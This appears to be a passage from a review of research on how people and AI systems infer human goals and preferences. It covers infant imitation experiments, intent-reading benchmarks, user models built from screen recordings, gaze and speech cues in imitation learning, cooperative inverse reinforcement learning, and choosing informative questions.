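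In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared engagement with what people say they want. In early 2023, they asked 806 Twitter users about posts that the platform's algorithm picked for them and about the latest posts from accounts they followed (the chronological feed). Of the political posts that the algorithm picked, 62% expressed anger and 46% were hostile to the other political side, compared with 52% and 38% in the chronological feed. Users said they slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, but not its choices of political posts, so engagement was a fair guide to what they said they wanted in general but a poor one for politics.

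This doesn't prove that people's stated wishes were their true ones. People may give the answer they think reflects well on them, or misjudge what they will enjoy. When the researchers ranked posts by stated preference instead, the feed contained less anger and hostility, but they warned that this ranking might also strengthen echo chambers. Someone who says they want to hear from both sides may still give a low rating to every post from the side they disagree with.

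Chan and colleagues raise the same difficulty for any test on real people. To check an inferred reward, researchers need to know the person's true reward. If they ask the person for it, they have to assume how the answer relates to what the person wants. If that assumption is wrong, a learner that makes the same mistake could pass the test. Chan and colleagues therefore used simulated people whose rewards they had set themselves.

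## How accurately do people and models read intent?

Researchers can look up what a simulated person wants, but experiments with real people need another source of correct answers. An actor can pretend to try something, annotators can write down what they think the person in a video wanted, or that person can say whether a guess is correct.

Questions about intent also differ. An observer who sees someone reach for a cupboard might name the goal (a mug), predict the next action (opening the door) or infer a lasting preference (tea over coffee). An observer can be good at one of these and bad at another. The copycat at the traffic light, for example, could predict only the next action.

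### Toddlers and failed attempts

Meltzoff (1995) devised a test for children too young to say what they think someone wants. He built five objects that no child could have seen before and showed them to 40 children aged 18 months. For one group of ten, an adult tried and failed three times to do something with each object. The adult pulled at the ends of a dumbbell-shaped toy, but his hand slipped off. He aimed a stick at a button and missed, and he dropped a loop beside the prong it was meant to hang on. His words and face showed no sign of failure. The child then had 20 seconds with the object.

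The children who saw the failed attempts completed 4.0 of the five acts on average, compared with 3.8 for children who had seen the adult succeed. Children who saw no demonstration completed 1.2, and those who saw the adult handle the objects without attempting the acts completed 1.0. If the children who saw the failed attempts had copied the adult's movements, they would have dropped the loop beside the prong too. Toddlers could also copy meaningless movements. Nine of the ten in the handling group copied at least one, such as pushing the ends of the dumbbell inwards.

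In a second experiment with 60 other toddlers, 60% of those who watched a person try and fail to pull the dumbbell apart then pulled it apart themselves. Only 10% did so after watching a device with mechanical pincers make the same pulling and slipping movements. Meltzoff concluded that toddlers interpret a person's movements, but not a machine's, in terms of goals.

The adult was acting, so his real aim was to slip convincingly. The test therefore measures whether toddlers see the goal that an adult viewer would see, a visible, immediate goal involving a single object.

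Children may also have inferred the intended result from the objects themselves. Huang, Heyes and Charman (2002), in *Infants’ Behavioral Reenactment of “Failed Attempts”*, repeated the experiment with 40 children aged about 19 months and added a condition in which children saw each object before and after the act, while a screen hid the act itself.

| What the child saw | Acts completed within 20 seconds | Acts completed as the child's first action |
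|---|---|---|
| The whole act | 76% | 60% |
| Failed attempts | 54% | 32% |
| The object before and after | 48% | 26% |
| Irrelevant handling | 25% | 12% |

Children who never saw the adult touch the objects did about as well as those who watched him fail. When the researchers counted only first actions, children who saw failed attempts did not do reliably better than those who saw irrelevant handling. In another experiment, showing children the relevant parts next to each other was enough. Huang and colleagues suggest that the toddlers may have worked out what the objects could do, rather than what the adult was trying to do with them.

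That explanation doesn't easily account for the results with Meltzoff's machine, which moved the dumbbell in much the same way but rarely led children to pull it apart. The before-and-after group had also seen the finished result, while the failed-attempt group had not, so the two groups could have reached similar scores through different reasoning. Still, some of the success in the original study probably came from the toys, and a score of four out of five overstates how much the toddlers learned from the adult's behaviour.

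### The lamp and the blanket

People can also learn about a goal from the options that someone passed up. In 2002, Gergely, Bekkering and Király tested whether infants do this, in an experiment described in *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act* (Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues, 2017). Fourteen-month-olds watched an adult switch on a lamp by touching it with her forehead. Some infants could see that her hands were free. For others, she pretended to be cold and held a blanket around herself with both hands. A week later, 69% of the infants who had seen her free hands touched the lamp with their foreheads, compared with 21% of those who had seen her hold the blanket.

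Gergely and colleagues argued that the infants were reasoning about what else the adult could have done. If her hands were free and she still used her head, the head touch must have some advantage. If her hands were full, she had no choice, and an infant with free hands didn't need to copy her.

Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking ‘Rational Imitation’ in 14-Month-Old Infants*, suspected that the blanket distracted the infants. They first reproduced the pattern, with 10 of 14 infants copying the head touch when the adult's hands were free and 4 of 14 when they were not. For another group, the adult wore the blanket throughout a five-minute warm-up and kicked a ball to the infant instead of throwing it. By the time she touched the lamp, the infants were used to the blanket, and 11 of 15 copied her. Her hands were as full as before, so infants who reasoned about her alternatives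 should have copied her no more often. The researchers also tried distracting infants with red smiley faces while the adult's hands were free. Eight of 15 copied the head touch, not reliably different from either of the first two groups.

Markus Paulus and colleagues proposed that infants may copy the head touch more readily when the adult's hands are on the table, because infants put their own hands there to lean forward. Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012), in *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation*, replied that the results behind this proposal have other explanations. Heimann and colleagues then ran two studies with 63 children in total. Nearly half copied the head touch, but whether the adult's hands were visible made no reliable difference. The adult did not pretend to be cold, and only ten children in the first study saw her hands, so the studies could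 have missed a moderate difference.

The evidence that one-year-olds consider what else an adult could have done is therefore weak. Adults clearly can do this, as they did when the dot in Chris Baker and colleagues' mazes didn't go through a gap in the wall.

### Copying steps that do nothing

People who can see a goal still copy steps that don't help to reach it, which psychologists call over-imitation. In *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, Horner and Whiten (2005) showed young chimpanzees and 3- to 4-year-old children how to use a tool to get a reward out of an opaque or clear puzzle box. Some of the steps were unnecessary. *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children* reports that chimpanzees that could see how the box worked went for the reward, while the children copied both necessary and unnecessary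 steps. *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* reports that later studies found over-imitation in adults and in several cultures but not in other apes.

Laboratory volunteers might copy everything because they think the experimenter expects it. To rule this out, Whiten, Allan and colleagues (2016), in *Social Learning in the Real-World*, put a transparent puzzle box among the games at Edinburgh Zoo. When a visitor came near, a researcher posing as another visitor slid a bolt off the top and poked a stick into the hole beneath, where it hit a false ceiling. She then opened a door at the front and used the stick to pull out the reward.

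Of 100 visitors who watched her and then got the reward themselves, 84 repeated some or all of the useless steps. Only 18 of 121 visitors who hadn't seen her did any of them. Adults copied as much as children, and nobody knew they were in an experiment. The visitors may have believed that the steps were necessary, or that they were supposed to use the box this way.

Over-imitation is a problem for any system that learns from recordings. A learner that watched these visitors would see 84 in 100 slide the bolt, and might take that as strong evidence that the bolt matters, even though they had all copied the same performance rather than reaching that conclusion independently. Cooks and gamers who learned from the same popular video could mislead a learner in the same way.

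### Choosing the right answer about a video

Computer scientists have adapted some of the infant experiments for machines. The Baby Intuitions Benchmark and AGENT, both from 2021, show a model animations of simple figures pursuing goals, then test whether it rates an action that doesn't fit a figure's goal as more surprising than one that does. MMToM-QA, from 2024, uses video and text to test models with questions about the goals and beliefs of people in simulated homes.

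IntentQA is a benchmark of five-option multiple-choice questions about videos of real people. Some questions ask why a person did something, such as why a man points at a screen (to guide a child's attention). Others ask how someone pursued an intention, what happened before an action, or what the person will do next.

In April 2026, Rahimi, Grislain and colleagues presented *IntentVLM*, a system for answering these questions. A network with 8 billion parameters that handles video and language proposes up to five goals that could explain what the person is doing. A second network, with 4 billion parameters, picks the one that fits best. The system compares possible goals, as inverse planning does, but the second network learns to choose among them from labelled examples.

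The main result concerns only the second network, which chose among the five answers the benchmark provided. It was right 79.9% of the time on one set of held-out questions and 85.2% on another. The best earlier system had scored 57.6% on the second set, and people scored 78.5%.

The model may still be worse than people at reading intentions. A GPT model that received the text but not the video scored 51.6%, compared with 20% for guessing, so the wording of the questions and answers helps considerably in picking the right answer. Rahimi and colleagues acknowledge that models can exploit such shortcuts in the answer options. They also trained their model on thousands of similar examples, so it could have learned what kind of answer the benchmark's writers preferred. People disagreed with the official answer more than a fifth of the time, so a model can outscore them by matching the answer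 key more often, even though the people in the videos presumably never confirmed that the key was right.

### Saying what someone wants without a list

A robot in a kitchen doesn't have five answers to choose from, so Rahimi and colleagues also tested the whole system without options and compared its answers with the official ones. The table shows the results for the second set of questions, on two scales that run up to 100. "Shared words" measures how many words the two answers have in common, and "similar meaning" compares numerical summaries of the two sentences.

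| System | Shared words | Similar meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 4-billion-parameter model with no training on intentions | 19.8 | 41.0 |
| The same model trained to answer directly | 13.2 | 35.9 |
| *IntentVLM*, which proposes goals and then chooses | 19.2 | 34.7 |

Training the model to answer directly made its answers less similar to the official ones, in both wording and meaning. Proposing goals first recovered most of the loss in shared words but none of the loss in meaning, so the full system did slightly worse than a smaller model with no training on intentions. On the first set of questions, the full system's answers shared slightly more words with the official answers than the untrained model's did, but were again less similar in meaning.

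These scores don't show how often the answers were right. "Make tea" and "prepare a hot drink" could both correctly describe the same person's goal, yet they share no words. "Make tea" and "make toast" are different goals that share half their words. Judging open answers properly would require a person to read them, ideally the one in the video.

The results also show little about the system's typical mistakes, because Rahimi and colleagues break down the scores only by type of question. On the first set, the model answered about 85% of questions correctly on why someone acted and 75% on what came before or after. On the second set, it scored about 84% on both. The published scores combine questions about the next act with questions about the past, so they don't show how well the model predicts what someone will do. This matters because predictions of the next act are the only answers that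 can be checked against later frames of the video without an annotator.

Rahimi and colleagues assume that the people in the videos aren't deceptive and aren't pursuing goals they cannot reach. This lets them use a person's actions as a guide to what the person wants. The assumption also excludes cases such as someone searching a cupboard for a mug that isn't there.

### Learning about a user from their screen

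Screen recordings can train agents to operate software, but they also contain evidence about the person using it. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that turns such evidence into written statements about the user. If a friend's wedding invitation appears on the screen, the system might record that the user has been invited to a wedding (confidence 1.0) and that they need to buy or rent a suit (confidence 0.4).

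A language model writes each statement, explains its reasoning and rates its confidence from 1 to 10, which the system rescales to between 0 and 1. The model also estimates how quickly the statement will go out of date, since "is debugging a memory leak" will stop being true sooner than "is a PhD student". When new evidence arrives, the system searches for related statements and revises them. In one example, it had recorded that the user sometimes looked at ice cream recipes while writing. After the user sent ice cream recipes to a colleague during a meeting, it concluded with full confidence that such recipes regularly distracted the user.

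Shaikh and colleagues tested the system by asking users whether its statements about them were true. Eighteen people gave it their last 200 emails, and each judged ten of its statements. They marked 76% as true, including every statement with the highest confidence. In a second test, five people let a version of the system watch their screens for five days, and they marked 79% of the sampled statements as true.

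A user is in a better position than an annotator to know what they want, but a statement can be true without being informative. For example, one participant marked as true a statement that they were aware of the risks of investing, which would hold for most adults. Simpler versions of the system, which couldn't search their earlier statements, were about as accurate on the emails, at 73% and 74%, though participants preferred the full system's statements when they compared them side by side. A stricter test would mix in statements about somebody else and check whether users rejected them.

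### Does the system know when it is guessing?

An assistant that acts on these statements needs to know which ones to trust. Shaikh and colleagues measured this with the Brier score,

(1/n) Σ_i (p_i − y_i)²,

where p_i is the system's confidence in statement i, and y_i is 1 if the user judged it true and 0 if not. Lower is better. A confidence of 0.8 adds 0.04 to the sum if the statement is true and 0.64 if it is false.

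The full system scored 0.17 on the emails, much better than the 0.36 of a version that revised its statements but couldn't search for related ones. Shaikh and colleagues describe 0.17 as well calibrated. But since 76% of the statements were true, a system that gave every statement a confidence of 0.76 would have scored almost the same, 0.76 × 0.24 = 0.18, without distinguishing good guesses from bad ones. Setting that confidence would have required knowing the overall accuracy in advance.

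The score on the screen recordings was 0.28, worse than the 0.25 a system would get by giving every statement a confidence of 0.5. Most of the error came from too little confidence in true statements. Shaikh and colleagues prefer this to overconfidence because an underconfident assistant is less likely to act on false beliefs about the user, but such an assistant is also less likely to act on true ones. The result comes from only five participants, so it is a rough guide at best.

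The accuracy figures also combine different kinds of statement. "Is an employee at this company" is a fact that may be written on the screen. "Is struggling with fixing bugs" describes a temporary state. "Prioritizes communicating with their advisor over other people" is a lasting preference, though the user may have shown it only because a deadline was close. Participants marked examples of all three as true, but Shaikh and colleagues do not report accuracy for each kind, so the 79% figure doesn't show how well the system infers preferences.

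Some of the assistant's help suggests that it picked up preferences. One participant enjoyed planning trips, and the assistant offered a few ideas for their honeymoon instead of a complete plan, which they liked. Another had been watching people play video games online, and the assistant used the moments that participant paused and replayed to find new players who used the same character. Participants rated a quarter of the assistant's suggestions 6 or 7 out of 7. These ratings depend on the assistant's skill as well as how well it understood the user.

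### Mistakes and privacy

In the email test, the system inferred from a phishing message, with fairly high confidence, that the recipient was interested in its contents. It had treated something that happened to the user as the user's choice. Other versions of this error came from relying on a narrow record. Some users' models gave too much weight to one hobby or recent purchase, and one participant complained that the emails in their account did not represent their life. The screen recordings missed whatever people did on their phones.

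Shaikh and colleagues ran the study on open models and servers that they controlled, and stored the email users' statements on the users' own computers. Before recording new information, the system also estimates whether the user would expect it to be kept. Even so, users flagged 7 of 180 statements from the email test as privacy violations. One user was surprised to see friends named. Those friends had presumably not agreed to take part, and storing the data on the user's own machine doesn't solve that problem.

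Another participant was uncomfortable that the system had saved inferences about sensitive topics. The system had treated this as acceptable because the participant had discussed those topics with other people.

An ethics board limited the screen study to five participants, and the researchers recruited acquaintances and friends of acquaintances. One of them said, "If I didn't know you and trust you, I would never install this thing." People who agree to such a study may differ from those who would refuse, and they may judge the results more forgivingly. Over time, some participants forgot that the system was watching, and two wanted to keep it after the study ended.

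Participants did not always welcome accurate statements. The system correctly inferred that one participant was unhappy with their job, and another said they would rather hide even true statements about their abilities. This second participant also suggested that the system ask the user when it wasn't confident about a statement.

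## What do words, gaze and questions add to watching?

Asking people what they want can clear up what watching leaves uncertain, but it takes up their time. Speech and gaze require less effort from them. Many people already talk while they record themselves, and with an eye tracker they only have to look at a screen.

### What players say while they play

Some Minecraft players announce what they are about to do, such as chopping down trees to make an axe. About 17,000 hours of the videos that OpenAI collected had closed captions. These captions offer evidence about the player's goal. With a caption, c, the cloned policy's average over possible goals becomes

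π(a | h, c) = Σ_g p(g | h, c) π(a | h, g),

so "I need wood" should make chopping more likely when the player reaches a tree.

OpenAI's Minecraft team trained a smaller version of their policy on the captioned videos. They cut each video into 30-second pieces and, at every frame, gave the policy all the words from that piece's captions. Then they replaced the captions with their own sentences and ran 1,000 five-minute games with each sentence. The agent travelled farther when the sentence was about exploring or finding water, and it collected more seeds, wood or dirt when the sentence mentioned that item.

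Other sentences had little effect. The team could not get the agent to gather flowers or hunt, and saw no sign that "I'm going to make a house" brought it closer to building one. When they prompted it to make a wooden pickaxe but it had the materials for a stone one, it often made the stone one. Players nearly always make their tools in the same order, so the history already predicts the next tool, and the videos probably contain few players who say they will make a worse one. The team concluded that the steering was too weak to be useful.

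The captions were also a rough guide to intent, because every frame received all the words from its half-minute. A remark about something that had just gone wrong could be attached to frames from before it happened. This was an early test from 2022. Newer robot policies are given instructions that are usually written to describe the task, which a player's chatter may not do.

### Where people look

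Eye tracking shows which parts of a scene a person attended to. *GABRIL* uses this to discourage a cloned policy from relying on the rest. For each frame, the researchers build a mask, g, with bright spots where the player looked. They include glances from nearby frames, with less weight. In Atari games, a glance three frames earlier or later counts about a third as much as a present one. They then train the policy to minimise

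error in predicting the action + λ‖m − g‖²,

where m is a map of where the policy's image network is most active and λ sets how much gaze matters. The finished policy doesn't need an eye tracker.

The researchers recorded 1,160 minutes of people playing 15 Atari games. On average, adding gaze raised scores by 13.0% over ordinary cloning. OREO, a method that hides random objects during training and doesn't use gaze, gained just as much. When the screen also showed a symbol for the player's previous action, as in de Haan and colleagues' tests, gaze raised scores by 27.1% and OREO by 11.3%. Gaze reduced the harm from this misleading symbol but didn't always remove it. In Demon Attack, the symbol cut the ordinary clone's score from 734 to 263, and gaze brought it back to 437.

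The researchers added the symbol to the training images, so the players may never have seen it. A real dashboard light would be harder to rule out because drivers sometimes glance at it. Using gaze improved the driving score by about 8% in simulation. The method isn't designed for the copycat problem, because gaze data showing that a driver looked at the traffic light doesn't stop a policy from repeating the previous action.

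Researchers can also collect gaze after a demonstration has been recorded. In *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), people watched videos of simulated robot tasks while an eye tracker recorded where they looked, and a policy trained with this gaze data outperformed one trained without it. This could work for videos already online, but it records what a viewer found important, which the demonstrator may have overlooked.

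The demonstrator's own gaze could be more useful for inferring preferences. It could show whether the person who walked past the mug on the drying rack had noticed it, or whether a shopper saw the cheaper peanuts. Neither study tested this, and people also look at things they don't want, such as a spill.

### Saying what matters

A person can also point out the relevant objects directly. Suppose a robot learns to pick up a cup from demonstrations in which a bowl always stands 10 cm to the right of the cup. If the cup is at position c and the bowl at b, the robot could reach for

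x = w c + (1 − w)(b − 10)

with any value of w, because b − 10 always equals c. Another hundred demonstrations with the same layout would not narrow down w. If the person says that only the cup matters, the robot can set w to 1.

*CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this for linear policies and gives people two ways to supply the missing information. They can stick small markers on important objects and name objects aloud as they demonstrate. The software blacks out everything else in the images and trains a policy on what remains. A second network then learns to extract the same features from the full images, so the robot can later work without markers or speech.

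In one simulated task, the robot had to pick up a red block that had appeared only on the left or right of the table during training. With 120 demonstrations, the method nearly always succeeded when the block was in the middle, while each of the other methods succeeded less than 20% of the time.

Ten people then taught a real robot to put a cup under a coffee machine, with five minutes for each way of teaching. They gave about 11 demonstrations when they only steered the robot, and about 9 when they also used markers and speech. Dai and colleagues pooled the recordings and trained each method on about seven minutes of them. The robot succeeded more than 77% of the time with the markers and speech, and about 40% without them.

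Eight of the ten people had worked with robots before, so others might choose less useful markers. Dai and colleagues warn that people may forget an essential object or name an irrelevant one. The software would then black out something the robot needs, or leave in something that can mislead it. A marker also shows only that an object matters, so the robot still needs the demonstrations to learn whether to approach a laptop, for example, or keep away from it.

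### Doing a task and showing it

People can also convey more by changing how they act. Suppose the mugs are ahead of a person and to the left, and the juice is ahead and to the right. The person can fetch a mug by stepping forward and then left, or left and then forward. Both routes are equally short, but a first step forward would suit fetching juice just as well. To show an observer where the mugs are, the person should step left first.

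Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, model this by assuming that a teacher chooses a path, j, according to how well it would reveal the reward function, R, to an observer:

P_show(j | R) ∝ P_observe(R | j)^α.

P_observe is the observer's belief after seeing the path, calculated by inverse planning, and α sets how strongly the teacher favours the clearest path.

Their experiments suggest that people do something similar. In one, 59 people moved through a grid with three possible goals. Some were paid for reaching the goal, and others were paid based on how well a partner who watched them performed. For two of the goals, one route was clearer than the other. People paid for their partner's performance took the clearer route in 1.8 of three attempts on average, compared with 1.05 for people paid for reaching the goal.

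In a second experiment, people lost points on some colours of tile, while other colours were safe. People who were just doing the task took efficient routes, which reveal little about tiles that aren't on the way. People who were demonstrating the task went out of their way to cross safe colours and sometimes walked back and forth over them. They returned to a tile 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for the others. An ordinary inverse reinforcement learning method learned the tiles' values better from the people who were demonstrating, although it assumed they were only doing the task.

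*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) treats teaching as part of a game between a person and a robot. Both receive the same reward, which depends on what the person wants, but only the person knows what that is. The robot's aim is to help, so it would learn to get coffee for the person rather than for itself. Because the person benefits when the robot learns, acting less efficiently now can leave the person better off later if it teaches the robot more.

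Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that efficient behaviour is not, in general, the best way to teach a robot, even when the robot expects it. In one of their examples, a person makes two office supplies, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 each of paperclips and staples. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to the person and a staple 0.48. If the person considered only the value of their own two items, they would make two paperclips. The robot would infer a preference for paperclips and make 90, worth 46.8. If the person makes one of each instead, they lose 0.04, but a robot that infers indifference makes 50 of each, worth 50.

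A robot could learn still more if it knew that the person was teaching. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents faster ways to solve games in which a person and a robot cooperate. In the solutions, the person teaches and the robot interprets the actions as teaching, so the person gets more reward.

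A robot may not know whether someone is teaching. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives the example of a robot that must learn whether it may walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, someone going about their day uses the grass half the time and the pavement half the time, while a teacher always uses the grass to show that it is allowed. If grass is forbidden, both use the pavement.

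Suppose the robot is undecided about whether grass is allowed and sees someone on the pavement. If it assumes the person is behaving ordinarily, the probability that grass is allowed falls to 0.5 / (0.5 + 1), or one in three. If it assumes the person is teaching, the probability falls to zero. A robot that wrongly assumes teaching can therefore become certain that grass is forbidden when it is allowed. Wrongly assuming ordinary behaviour leaves the robot less certain than it could be, but it still guesses correctly that grass is forbidden.

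Milli and Dragan prove that, in any such cooperative game, a robot that wrongly assumes a person is teaching does no better than one that wrongly assumes they aren't. The proof requires only that the robot responds as well as possible to the kind of person it assumes, and that a teacher does at least as well as a non-teacher with a robot that doesn't expect teaching.

They then tried both assumptions on the data from Ho and colleagues' coloured tiles. Assuming ordinary behaviour worked at least as well, even for people who were trying to teach. One reason is that these people varied, and the teaching model described only 70% of them better than the ordinary model did. In simulations, this variation explained only part of the result. Online video also mixes tutorials with footage of people who aren't teaching, so assuming ordinary behaviour looks like the safer default.

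### Choosing a question

A learner that can ask should choose the question whose answer it expects to reduce its uncertainty most. This expected reduction is called information gain. If G is the person's goal and A their answer, it is

I(G; A) = H(G) − E[H(G | A)],

where H measures uncertainty in bits. One bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely goals.

Suppose a person in the kitchen is equally likely to want a mug or juice. The table compares three questions, with assumed chances of each answer.

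| Question | Chance of "yes" if they want a mug | Chance of "yes" if they want juice | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you want something from the kitchen? | 100% | 100% | 0 bits |
| Do you want something cold? | 20% | 90% | 0.40 bits |
| Is it in the cupboard? | 100% | 0% | 1 bit |

The first question is useless because it gets the same answer either way. The second helps but isn't conclusive, because some people want a mug for a cold drink. The third settles the matter. De Haan and colleagues used a similar idea by choosing queries about situations where their learner's candidate policies disagreed.

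In a study from October 2026, Merker and colleagues use information gain to choose questions about what a demonstration left out. Their robot shows a person two possible movements and asks which is better. It first sorts the features of the task, such as the distance to a laptop, into three groups. It keeps what it learned about features the demonstrations covered well, discards what it learned about those they covered badly, and assumes that irrelevant features don't matter. It is then most uncertain about the badly covered features, so the most informative questions tend to be about those. It can also tell the person which feature to focus on.

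In simulation, the sorting improved the robot's choices by 13.0% after five questions, compared with choosing questions by information gain alone. In a test with 12 people, the sorting and the explanations each helped, and using both helped most. Explanations also reduced participants' reported workload from about 25 to 17 on a 100-point scale. But the researchers told participants which goal to teach the robot, so the study measured how well people could convey that goal, not whether the robot could discover participants' own goals.

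Questions can also uncover wishes that people don't think to mention. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2025) describes a tourist who asks for a route to an art museum. The tourist expects to walk across the river and through the city centre, and doesn't know there is a metro. They may be looking forward to the walk, but they don't say so because they think it is unavoidable. A recording of the tourist crossing the bridge wouldn't show whether they wanted to walk, because they would cross it whether or not they enjoyed the view.

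Tulli and colleagues' method lists the places that the person believes every route must pass through and treats each as a possible unstated goal. It asks the person about these candidates until one plan covers all the goals that remain possible, or until it is clear that no plan can satisfy the person. In three of four simulated environments on the largest grids, this reduced the number of questions by about 72% compared with asking about every candidate. The simulated users always answered correctly, and the method has not yet been tested on people.

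### When a question is worth asking

Even a good question can bother a person more than it helps. After the person in the narrow kitchen takes one step towards the mugs, the probability that they want a mug is 88%. If a wrong guess wastes a minute, a robot that fetches a mug at this point wastes about 7 seconds on average, which may be less annoying than an interruption. If the robot waits for a second step, the average falls to about 1 second. A question is more useful when a mistake would be serious, or when watching longer wouldn't help, as with the tourist.

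Questions can also influence the answers. In Merker and colleagues' simulations, telling people to focus on one neglected feature helped at first, but the robot's choices then got worse because the answers didn't show how to balance that feature against the others, and the robot gave it too much weight. One participant wasn't sure how much to prioritise the named feature, and another preferred to decide the balance themselves. Participants didn't reliably prefer the versions with explanations. Outside the laboratory, someone who has never thought about how close a mug should come to a laptop might form a preference because the robot asked.

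People may also behave differently once they know that a system is learning from them. In Ho and colleagues' experiments, people walked back and forth over tiles only because they knew that a partner would learn from them. A learner that mistook this for everyday behaviour could conclude that they enjoyed it. Tests that change the situation, such as the repeated failures that Biechy and colleagues use to expose bias, can be even more disruptive.

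A learner could avoid some of this by recording ordinary behaviour and asking about it afterwards. But the person would then have to remember why they opened the cupboard, and might give a plausible reason instead of the real one.
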